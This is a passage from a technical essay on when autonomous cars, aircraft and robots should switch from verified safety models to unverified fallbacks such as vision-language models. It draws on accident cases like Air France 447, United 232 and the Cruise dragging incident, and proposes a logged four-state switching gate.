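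Christensen and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model may contain knowledge that the machine's own models lack. Fires and divers' warning flags are rare in the data used to train a vessel's object detectors, while a vision-language model has learned from images and text across the internet. Their harbour tests support this argument for hazards that depend on understanding what an object means. The argument doesn't apply to the car on ice, because recognising an icy road in a picture is different from estimating its grip.

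A fallback's confidence may also be wrong. Suppose the unverified model gives the swerve an 80% chance of success, well above the required 60%. If the true chance is 55%, swerving causes an average of 180 units of harm, compared with 160 for braking. Designers also can't simply list the situations in which to trust a learned model, because its region of competence is implicit in its training data, as Christensen and colleagues note.

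Requiring higher confidence doesn't solve this, because an overconfident model can output 99% as easily as 80%. Using several models doesn't solve it either if they were all trained on the same dry roads, since they may all make the same mistake. Physical tests are more convincing, and as few as six successful swerves in a row would support a success rate above 60% with 95% confidence. But the tests would have to match the speed, distance and type of ice in the real emergency, which are hard to know in advance.

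*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that looks for places where a robot in trouble could go. For a simulated drone, it uses a vision-language model to find places that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The model finds safe places but sometimes also picks spots near people or cars, and it doesn't account for how the drone can move. FORTRESS partly addresses these problems by using separate steps to identify dangerous areas and plan a path around them.

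According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, FORTRESS classifies a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. This filter is useful, but it is weak in unfamiliar conditions, where the danger may not resemble any known failure. It may also be too slow for the car on ice, which has 3.7 seconds, because a query to the vision-language model can take several seconds. A hovering drone can wait for the answer, and so can a vessel holding its position, as long as that position is safe.

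### Attacks, false alarms and incentives

An attacker who can fake a mismatch can activate the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn that even ordinary runtime assurance adds components that can fail or be attacked.

An attacker can also force a machine to stop, but this is a weak defence of the fallback because the designers at least chose the stop in advance. It is more effective to limit the fallback to manoeuvres checked beforehand, as on the vessel. An attacker could still trigger the wrong manoeuvre at a bad moment, but could no longer make the machine carry out an arbitrary command.

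False alarms have a similar effect without an attacker. Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle on a dry road, and a faulty reading suggests ice. Braking would stop it after 25 m with no harm done, while a swerve risks a crash for nothing. If a fraction f of such alarms is false, and a swerve is equally likely to succeed either way, the success rate it needs rises from 60% to

`0.6 + 0.4f`

If half the alarms are false, swerving must succeed more than 80% of the time to be better than stopping. Checking the reading against another sensor lowers the share of false alarms, which makes the fallback both safer and easier to justify.

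False alarms also reduce trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected that after a single unnecessary pull-up, pilots would switch off the F-16 system and lose its protection. The engineers therefore studied how long the system could wait before pulling up. In 1995, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers concluded that a pull-up with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. An unverified fallback needs a similar study, which is harder because its manoeuvre may take longer than expected.

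The last objection is that an unverified fallback makes gaps in the proofs easier for the manufacturer to ignore, because the car usually carries on without an accident. If the car stopped whenever its verified models failed, passengers would complain, and engineers would have a good reason to add a model for ice. Fulton and colleagues don't discuss incentives, but their advice to respond to a failed prediction with a corrected model and a new proof would maintain the pressure to close those gaps.

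This isn't a good reason to ban the fallback. A ban might encourage manufacturers to extend their proofs, but until they did, the people in the car 60 m from the obstacle would be worse off. We also can't assume that manufacturers will extend the proofs anyway. Better proofs let a car drive less cautiously, as the experiments with adaptive shields showed, but that benefit is smaller if an unverified model can already keep the car moving.

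A more practical reply is to count how often the machine uses its fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for this count alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. The same count would show whether a car often drives without a proof. To keep this count, µ-learning would need an explicit test for an empty set of models.

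## What happened when real aircraft and cars lost their normal protections?

No public count of this kind exists for unverified fallbacks. The nearest evidence comes from aircraft and cars that lost a protection they normally relied on and had to continue with something less trusted. Regulators had certified some of these systems and engineers had flight-tested others, but none had a safety proof like the braking car's. We can therefore learn little about formal verification from these cases, but they show what can go wrong when a system detects a fault and changes the rules it operates under.

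### How an Airbus drops its limits

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit the aircraft's pitch, bank, speed, load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law works much like a shield, because the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

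This protection depends on airspeed. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the computers take three airspeed measurements and use the middle one. If one reading is too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. They also change to alternate law if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

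Alternate law in this form keeps the load limit but replaces the angle-of-attack protection with a stall warning. Direct law, a further step down, has no protections, and the stick directly sets the position of the control surfaces.

Justified Speculative Control has a similar structure, since a failed check frees an unverified controller from its restrictions. The Airbus version is more cautious because it keeps some of the limits and the controller it frees is a trained pilot.

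### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. In the BEA's worked example, such a blockage makes an aircraft flying at 272 knots show 97 knots. Having three probes protects well against a fault in one, but all three were exposed to the same cloud.

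At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board, although no cockpit display had shown a wrong speed for much more than a minute.

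The change of law did not by itself make the aircraft fall. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds without the copilot's inputs, and the aircraft rolled slowly to the left while its pitch and altitude hardly changed. (This would not have worked indefinitely. In alternate law, an aircraft with too little thrust can slow down until it stalls, even if nobody touches the stick.)

The crew knew that something had changed, but the messages listed the consequences of the fault, not its cause. One message read "PROT LOST", although the load protection was still working. No message reported that the airspeeds were inconsistent, although the computers had detected it. The copilots noticed themselves that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

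The stall warning made matters worse. Its designers had disabled it at measured speeds below 60 knots because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work properly. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so from the cockpit this seemed to cause the stall. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was wrong but seemed to end the stall because it silenced the warning.

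A monitor that has stopped working because it is outside its valid range should never look or sound the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### Thirteen flights with the same fault

The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them. The aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight on 12, and the stall warning sounded on nine. None of the 13 left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it can fly safely. Five crews descended deliberately, one by 3,500 feet. Other altitude changes stayed within about 1,000 feet.

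Most of these successful crews held the aircraft steady or descended a little. The investigators found no sign that any of them had carried out the official procedure's memorised steps, such as setting a particular pitch angle.

Going back to automatic control was also risky. Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot during the fault, and two of them did so when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. A rule that treats sensors as reliable again as soon as two of them agree would have allowed the autopilot to be re-engaged in both cases.

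Airbus knew of 16 such incidents between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. It classed the fault as "major" because it assumed crews were trained in a procedure for it. In March 2009, the European regulator accepted this classification and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Air France first fitted the new probes to one of its aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

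According to the BEA, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the risk under control as long as no aircraft strayed far from its path, because a procedure existed. The crews of the uneventful flights had rarely used that procedure, so the flights were evidence of how pilots behave without it, even though they appeared to support it.

### United 232

On 19 July 1989, the fan disk of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight. According to the US NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems, and the engine's break-up tore away parts of the third. Within about a minute, the pilots could no longer move any control surface.

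The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered total hydraulic failure too remote to need a procedure, even though a Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems over Japan in 1985 and more than 500 people had died. Two other wide-body aircraft, in 1971 and 1981, had lost three of four systems and landed safely on the last one. Hydraulic systems designed to be separate can still pass close to the same engine.

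This crew knew what they had lost, because the hydraulic gauges read zero and the aircraft did not respond to the controls. As it rolled into a descending right turn, the captain reduced the left engine's thrust, and the wings came level. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger then took over the throttles, and for most of the remaining 44 minutes the crew controlled the aircraft using only the thrust of the two wing engines.

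More thrust on one side turns the nose away from that side, which makes the aircraft roll and so change direction. Adding thrust on both sides raises the nose. But without working elevators, an aircraft tends to rise and fall in a slow cycle called a phugoid. When the nose drops, the aircraft speeds up and gains lift. It then climbs, slows down and drops again. On the DC-10, each cycle took about a minute. Changes in thrust can reduce these swings or make them larger, depending on the timing.

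A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. At 215 knots, the average speed just before touchdown, an aircraft covers 2.2 to 4.4 km in that time. The crew therefore had to correct for errors they could not yet see.

The pilots reached the runway at Sioux City, but the aircraft was sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing tip hit first and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, and another passenger died of injuries 31 days later. The other 184 survived.

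The NTSB later put airline captains, instructors and test pilots in a simulator that reproduced the damage. They could control speed, direction, touchdown point or sink rate separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. Investigators concluded that training would not have helped and that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully.

This is the strongest case in the section for acting without a tested method. The aircraft could not stop, it was already rolling when the captain acted, and the crew had no certified way left to control it. The crew's improvisation should be compared with an uncontrolled crash, and by that standard it did extremely well.

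After the accident, the US regulator required all DC-10s to have a valve that closes when the third hydraulic system leaks in the tail. The valve saves enough fluid to work some of the wing controls and to move the tailplane trim at half speed. This gave the aircraft another trusted backup so that crews would not need to improvise.

### Making the improvisation testable

NASA designed a system for controlling an aircraft with engine thrust. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes how it worked on an MD-11, a three-engine airliner developed from the DC-10. The pilot selected a direction and a climb or descent angle with the ordinary autopilot knobs. Software compared these with the aircraft's actual motion and adjusted the engines. The MD-11 needed new software but no new hardware.

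The aviation journalist Warwick reported that similar flights with an F-15 fighter took place in April 1993. The MD-11 landed on 29 August 1995 in what NASA describes as the first landing of a transport aircraft under engine power alone.

The computer controlled the aircraft much better than pilots working the throttles by hand. It kept the flight path within half a degree of the pilot's command in smooth air and within one degree in light to moderate turbulence. New pilots could make a successful approach on the first attempt in smooth air, but needed three or four attempts in turbulence because the aircraft turned sluggishly. When the software also followed the airport's landing beam, all 16 demonstration pilots succeeded on the first attempt.

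Burcham and colleagues report 25 hours of flight tests and three landings. For 25 minutes, at altitude, the crew turned off all three hydraulic systems. An aircraft without working elevators settles at a particular speed. Engineers had predicted that losing the hydraulics would raise that speed by 20 knots, but in flight it fell by 20. The pilots had no direct control over speed, so this 40-knot error could have mattered a great deal on a real approach. The F-15's simulator had needed even more correction before it matched the aircraft.

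In another test, the researchers simulated a total hydraulic failure for two pilots who had never seen the system. A notice explained what had failed, that a backup existed and how to switch it on. The pilots engaged the backup at once, practised with it, and flew an approach down to 20 feet. The aircraft then floated along the runway, and they chose to climb away after passing most of it. In this simulator, the hydraulic failure still raised the speed by 20 knots, an effect that the flight tests contradicted. The test is good evidence that a clear notice can replace a lot of training, but it gives less support to the idea that the pilots could have landed.

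Practice in one condition can also mislead a crew about how the aircraft will behave in another. Burcham and colleagues describe a B-52 bomber that lost hydraulic control of its tail in 1974. The crew tested the throttles and airbrakes at 10,000 feet and concluded that they could land. Then they lowered the landing gear, and the aircraft lost 8,000 feet before they regained control. It broke apart on landing, but all eight crew members survived. Later test flights produced a procedure for this kind of failure. When a similar failure occurred in 1981, the crew followed the procedure and landed hard but without injuries.

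### Controllers that adapt in flight

NASA's thrust software followed fixed rules, whereas an adaptive controller changes its own settings as the aircraft flies. Adaptive controllers have a mixed flight record, although they seem well suited to unexpected conditions.

One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive controller that adjusted how strongly it reacted to errors. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected this aircraft as it climbed to the edge of space. The pilot, Michael Adams, probably misread an instrument that could show either of two quantities, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller then began a violent pitching oscillation and failed to reduce its response as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

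The controller did not cause the original loss of heading. But it was supposed to adjust to changing air density, and it failed to do so after the spin had taken the aircraft far outside normal flight.

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the flight controls of a modified F-15 while engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the pilots also experienced a tendency towards oscillations in roll, which measuring pitch alone would have missed.

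Both cases suggest testing the aircraft and its controller together, because a correction in one direction can cause problems in another. Neither case rules out adaptive fallbacks.

### Two cars that stopped

A car's usual fallback is to stop, sometimes after pulling over. Two events in San Francisco show that stopping in place and pulling over carry different risks.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 3 m/s (7 mph). She survived with serious injuries.

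The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been far better than pulling over. Designers had chosen the pull-over manoeuvre in advance, but doing it safely still depended on correctly detecting what was around and beneath the car, which the software had failed to do.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to federal authorities, as the company admitted in 2024. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within a month of the crash, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

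On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Many cars sent requests at once, and Waymo said the resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Some cars stood still at junctions, and the company paused its service.

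It is sensible for one car to wait for confirmation, but dozens waiting at the same time can block other traffic, including emergency vehicles. This approach relied on the assumption that only a few cars would need help at any moment, and tests on single cars could not have revealed that this assumption was weak.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Assumption that failed | What took over | What people knew |
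|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | At least two airspeeds are right | Copilots with fewer limits | That protections were lost, but not why |
| United 232 | Hydraulic systems fail separately | Crew using engine thrust | That every hydraulic system had failed |
| X-15 | The controller will adjust to denser air | The same controller stayed on | The pilot probably misread a display |
| Cruise | The crash was a side impact | Automatic pull-over | Regulators' written report omitted the dragging |
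| Waymo | Few cars need help at once | Waiting for remote staff | Staff had a backlog of requests |

In three of these cases, a single cause led to several failures that designers had treated as independent. Ice affected all the airspeed probes, one engine failure disabled every hydraulic system, and one power cut left many cars needing help from the same remote staff. Multiplying the small probabilities of separate failures would have greatly underestimated the risk.

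The cases also differ in whether acting was better than doing nothing. The Air France copilot and the Cruise car both made things worse by doing too much when the A330 was still close to level flight and the car was at rest. On United 232, doing nothing would have been fatal because the aircraft was already rolling. A useful first check is therefore whether the machine can safely stay as it is for a few more seconds.

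Having more time doesn't make up for bad information. The Air France crew had over four minutes from when the autopilot disconnected until impact, though they probably needed to act in the first one or two. For much of that time, their stall warning could stop when they made the stall worse and return when they began to correct it. The United crew had longer, but they also got accurate feedback from how the aircraft responded each time they moved a throttle.

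### The flights nobody hears about

These cases don't show how often a fallback works. Investigators write long reports about crashes, and journalists cover spectacular rescues, but when a pilot holds the aircraft level for a minute until the airspeed reading returns, the only record may be a short incident report.

The 13 flights with unreliable airspeed are the best correction to this bias, but they are not a random sample either. The BEA left out several other known events because it couldn't obtain enough data on them. Even in a random sample, 13 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to one in five, at 95% confidence. We can't add Air France 447 to get a rate of one in 14, since that flight is in the record because it crashed.

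Data on aircraft engine failures are better. The NTSB cites an industry study of 203 occasions between 1976 and 1983 when parts burst out of an engine. Only 12.3% caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. Someone who studied only the accidents would have concluded that such failures nearly always cause such damage. The study also related the failures to operating hours, so engineers could compare engine types. However, the investigators noted that no central body collected the records.

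Operators would need to record every activation of a fallback, including harmless ones and false alarms, along with the total hours or distance travelled. Each record should show what triggered the switch, how long the fallback was in control, what it did and how the event ended. To judge whether the fallback helped, analysts would also need comparable cases in which the machine stopped or kept following its old rules. Without that comparison, a high success rate might only mean that most activations were unnecessary.

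An operator needs about 3,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. A manufacturer could collect that many from a large fleet if false alarms counted, but false alarms are the easy cases. Genuine emergencies are much rarer, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulators and staged tests, which risk errors like the MD-11's 40-knot error.

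No airline or robotaxi operator appears to publish all these figures. US regulators collect crash reports for automated cars, and California has published reports of how often companies' test cars switched out of automated driving, but neither set of records covers every use of a fallback and its outcome. After the power cut, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This number is helpful but includes only the successes. To work out how often the cars failed, we would also need to know how many stopped and waited, and for how long.

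## What should control the switch to an unverified model, and the switch back?

Operators can count how often a car uses its unverified fallback only if the software defines exactly when the fallback begins and ends. Neither of Fulton and Platzer's algorithms does this, so both need a gate, which is a set of conditions for entering, using and leaving the fallback.

### Four states

A simple way to build the gate is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state only when a listed condition is true. Four states are enough for the braking car. In PROVED, the car takes only actions that are proved safe under its feasible models. In NO_PROOF, it makes a fixed emergency response, such as braking. In FALLBACK, it uses an unverified model to choose from a short list of manoeuvres. In RETURN, it has a proved action again but drives cautiously until it has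 had one continuously for a while.

```
proved(M, s):
    if M is empty: return no actions
    return the actions a where, for every model m in M,
        s is in m's safe set and m proves a safe from s

at every control step:
    s := the current state, from cross-checked sensors
    M := the verified models that fit the readings
    P := proved(M, s)

    if state is PROVED or RETURN, and P is empty:
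        state := NO_PROOF
    else if state is NO_PROOF or FALLBACK, and P is not empty:
        state := RETURN
    else if state is NO_PROOF and may_enter:
        state := FALLBACK
    else if state is FALLBACK and must_stop:
        state := NO_PROOF, and lock the fallback
    else if state is RETURN and may_resume:
        state := PROVED

    PROVED:    main controller chooses from P,
               or the backup does if the last check failed
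    NO_PROOF:  emergency response
    FALLBACK:  unverified model chooses from the permitted list
    RETURN:    backup chooses from P

    guarantee := (state is PROVED and the last check passed)
    if the state changed: tell the operator and log the reason
```

The second line is the most important. When no model is feasible, µ-learning counts every action as safe, but this version counts none as proved. P is then empty, so the car enters NO_PROOF and brakes. It can't enter FALLBACK in the same step and may never do so.

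P can also be empty when a model fits, if the car has slid too close to an obstacle and is outside that model's safe set. The log should record whether this happened or no model fit, since a better model of the brakes would help only if no model fit.

Most parts of this gate exist in published work. Fulton and Platzer supply the monitors and the set of feasible models. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that delay the return to normal control, notify the pilot and record each activation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report an unknown or degraded status when its assumptions fail. The four states, the combination of entry conditions and the rule for an empty M are a new synthesis that nobody has built or tested.

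### Opening the gate

Noisy sensors often cause false alarms, so one failed check is weak evidence that a model is wrong. The gate should remove a model from M only when the misfit persists. Until then, the guarantee is suspended and only the cautious backup drives, so a false alarm slows the car a little but doesn't permit any new behavior.

Before the system switches to the unverified model, a second sensor that works differently from the first should confirm the problem. On ice, a locked wheel stops turning while the car keeps sliding, so the wheel sensors may show strong braking when the car is barely slowing. A range sensor aimed at the obstacle doesn't have this weakness.

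The system should also not switch to the unverified model if a coarser verified model still offers an action proved safe, or if plain braking would probably do less harm than the fallback.

The last entry condition is that engineers have tested the fallback for this kind of failure. Testing a swerve on an icy track doesn't show that it will work with a burst tyre, so the car needs a list of failures and the manoeuvres tested for each, and it can enter FALLBACK only if the current failure is on that list.

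Those tests should measure warning time as well as accuracy. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models as safety monitors in three robotic case studies. The model that best classified the current situation did not always give the earliest or most useful warning.

The car on ice is travelling at 20 m/s with another car 60 m ahead. If it brakes in a straight line first, it has about 2.2 seconds before it is too close to steer around the other car. In that time it must confirm the misfit, cross-check the sensors and choose a manoeuvre, so a gate that needs three seconds would be too slow.

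### Checking a plan on the spot

A car with no prepared manoeuvre that it can prove safe might still be able to find one. In an ordinary Simplex system, engineers have to prove the backup controller safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their backup can be a neural network that nobody has verified, and it can even be wrong, because a trusted component called the decision module checks each of its plans during operation. Every control step has five parts:

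1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The decision module sends out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it stays and repeats.
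5. The vehicle moves, and the next step begins.

A plan passes only if it keeps the vehicle safe under every disturbance the model allows and ends with a command the vehicle could safely repeat forever. For example, a plan might end with a car stopped at the side of the road or an aircraft flying in a circle.

The vehicle must start with a plan that passes the safety check. After that, the decision module replaces the plan only with another that passes, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow, however bad its two controllers are. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and follows the stored plan. The main controller can take over again as soon as one of its proposals leads to a plan that passes.

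A decision module that rejected every proposal would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the main controller keeps control throughout. Each of the main controller's commands must leave a safe way out, the backup must always find one, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

Their first case study simulates robots that start around the edge of a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. In a run with seven robots, the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected that plan, and the stored plan guided the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and every robot still reached its target. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. In the seven-robot scenario, allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took about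 two milliseconds per check.

The second case study uses simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup consists of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, and when three used the networks directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft settled into an unprogrammed pattern resembling a roundabout.

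Black-Box Simplex also interfered less than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart by sending them on large detours. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

Half a foot of margin was enough in the 15-aircraft test because the decision module used the same equations as the simulated aircraft. On real aircraft, ordinary position errors would exceed that margin. A laptop would also be too slow. It could simulate one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, but if it simulated 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes almost two minutes, so a real system would need several processors or faster code.

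Black-Box Simplex needs no prior proof of the backup, but it needs a trusted model of the physics. When the car on ice doesn't move as its dry-road model predicts, the stored plan also loses its proof, because the decision module used that model to check it. The car can keep following the plan, but only as a best guess.

The method is still valuable if a coarser model still holds. Suppose engineers trust a steering model in which the tyres provide between 1.5 and 8 m/s² of grip. With 60 m left, the car reaches the obstacle in three seconds. In a simplified calculation, even 1.5 m/s² is enough to move it more than 3 m sideways and straighten it again in that time. If the next lane is clear, a decision module could approve this swerve for the whole range of grip, and the car would never leave PROVED. The unverified fallback seemed necessary only because a model of steering was missing.

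### What a refuted model can still rule out

With no trusted model left, the gate can't prove a manoeuvre safe, but it can still use the refuted dry-road model to rule some out. That model assumes 8 m/s² of grip, and the ice provides less, so any swerve that would fail with 8 m/s² will also fail on the ice.

With 12 m left at 20 m/s, for example, even a car on dry asphalt could move only about 1.5 m sideways before reaching the obstacle. That isn't enough to get around a car 1.8 m wide, so the car on ice should keep braking. To rule out swerving, the gate needs no information about the ice except that it is more slippery than dry asphalt.

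This works only if the designers know the direction of the model's error. If the tyres grip better than the model assumes, the model might rule out a swerve that would have succeeded.

Other constraints, such as a wall beside the road, don't involve grip. On the research vessel that Christensen and colleagues tested, the software discards any path that crosses or comes within 40 pixels of anything other than water in the camera image. A wrong model of the engine wouldn't affect that check.

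Some of these constraints come from learned detectors, which can fail too. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a verified safety layer may use a learned component's output. In their example, a lane detector informs a layer that guards against missed obstacles. The lane and obstacle detectors don't depend on each other's output, so an error in one can't spread directly to the other, but they share sensor inputs, so a dirty camera could still affect both. The gate should apply the same test and ignore any constraint that depends on the component that has just failed.

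Bansal and colleagues also do something better than simply blocking a bad proposal. Their safety layer sends back the constraints that the proposal broke and requests another. It overrides with a safe action of its own only if the second proposal also fails. A fallback could work like this too, if there is time, but the final step would differ. Their theorem assumes that the safety layer is operating in conditions where it always has a safe action available, and in FALLBACK that assumption has already failed. The car's last option is then its emergency response, which has no proof either.

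Constraints can also make the model they restrict perform worse. *VLSA* (2025) describes a safety layer for a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The layer takes only 0.356 ms per step, but avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The model may then behave erratically and fail to finish its task. Engineers should therefore test a fallback with its constraints switched on, because an unrestricted test doesn't cover the situations the constraints create.

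### Letting a language model choose the manoeuvre

Since 2024, several research groups have used language models or vision-language models to choose what a robot does in an unfamiliar situation. The unfamiliar part is usually the meaning of the scene rather than the physics. For example, a drone may have an accurate model of its own flight but no rule for a landing site that is on fire.

The AESOP system, from Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, has a fast part that compares a description of what the drone's camera sees with descriptions from normal operation. If it finds nothing similar, a slower part uses a language model to choose whether to carry on or head for one of a few recovery regions preselected by engineers, such as an open field. Until that choice is made, a planner keeps the drone on a course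 from which it can still reach all the regions that were available when the anomaly was detected, which usually means slowing down.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the region the language model had chosen. An earlier planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures are good evidence for the planner, but they don't measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test with descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 missed 11% of the dangerous scenes and raised the alarm on 10% of the harmless ones.

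The simulation allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay from a drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but the planner's guarantee always depends on the answer arriving within a time limit, and Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if it doesn't.

FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoids most of this delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. During normal flight, it spends about six seconds finding possible landing places and several more seconds listing what could go wrong, such as high temperatures or nearby people, then stores the results. After an alarm, it needs only 0.011 seconds to check for hazards and 1.28 seconds to plan a path. But on data from a walking robot in a room under construction,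 the best version of the hazard check recognised only 82% of the unsafe descriptions, and another version recognised 51%.

Christensen and colleagues let their model choose from at most 15 paths or hold position. People who looked at the same 40 harbour scenes found the best model's choice acceptable in 68% of them, compared with 45% for always holding position. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few scenes, with 95% intervals of 52 to 80% and 31 to 60%. The 68% also comes from a majority vote among three answers, whereas the vessel uses a single answer.

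Two systems for robot arms use weaker checks. In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model takes over the arm every ten steps, looks for a failure and outputs a recovery movement that the arm can execute directly. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the arm back to a recent position that a learned predictor had rated as low-risk, then lets the main model try again. This reduced hazards by about 70% in simulated and real tasks without lowering the success rate. Moving back requires a system that can retrace its movements, which an arm often can but a car sliding on ice can't.

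| System | What the model chooses | Check before use | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | One of a few preset regions | Planner keeps each region within reach | 3.1 s or 18.9 s |
| FORTRESS | Landing places, in advance | Planner avoids obstacles and known hazards | 1.3 s after the alarm |
| Harbour vessel | One of up to 15 paths | Each path stays on open water | 16 s, or 30 s in the sea trial |
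| FailSafe | A recovery movement | Arm can execute it directly | Not comparable |

Only FORTRESS would meet the 2.2-second deadline of the car on ice. After 3.1 seconds of braking, that car has less than 8 m left. But even FORTRESS might not help much, because it plans with known equations of motion and leaves changing friction and wind to future work. AESOP's planner also needs a model of how the robot moves.

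In the best of these designs, a language model chooses the destination and conventional software checks the route. This division of labour is sensible while the robot moves normally, but if a fault changes how it moves, the route check is no longer reliable, and a good choice of destination won't make up for that.

### Limits, messages and records

Fallback mode should limit what the unverified model can do and for how long. The harbour vessel moves at one knot, or about half a metre per second, while its fallback is in control. A car on ice can't slow to that speed at once, but its controller can block acceleration and any steering beyond what engineers have tested. If a swerve takes three seconds, a four-second limit is better than an open-ended handover.

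The condition `must_stop` becomes true when this time runs out, when the operator intervenes, or when no manoeuvre on the list passes the constraints. It should also become true when the fallback's predictions turn out wrong, for example when the model predicted that the car would turn but it slides straight ahead. The lock then stays on until the car has returned to PROVED, which keeps the car from switching back and forth between braking and another attempt.

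Some failures happen before the fallback chooses anything. The harbour vessel holds position and alerts the operator if the answer is late or invalid, or if the list of paths is empty. The operator's joystick takes effect immediately, with at least half of the control authority at first and all of it after a short transition.

The F-16's ground collision system has to notify the pilot when a recovery begins and when it ends. A useful message also gives the cause, which the crew of Air France 447 never received. For the car, it might read "Brakes weak. No safety guarantee. Steering right, then stopping." Christensen and colleagues studied five sessions in which people remotely supervised the researchers' vessel. The operators needed to see at all times which mode the vessel was in and who had control, and they preferred short phrases to dense text. Five sessions is a very small sample, but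 the finding is plausible for anyone who has only seconds to react.

Hobbs and colleagues also list a requirement to record data about each automatic recovery. For an unverified fallback, the record should name the failed assumption, such as "brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²", and include the readings that contradicted it. It should also list the manoeuvres the gate checked and the reason for each rejection. FORTRESS can already log which hazards ruled out a plan. The car should write the first part of the record before the fallback acts, so a crash can't erase the reason for the switch.

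### Getting the guarantee back

The guarantee can return only when the model fits again and the car is inside the safe set. Suppose the car leaves the ice 15 m from an obstacle, still travelling at 20 m/s. The dry-road model fits again, but the car needs 25 m to stop. Justified Speculative Control would treat this as a return to normal. The gate keeps the guarantee off because the car is outside the safe set, which makes P empty. The car re-enters the safe set if it steers past the obstacle and has a clear road ahead.

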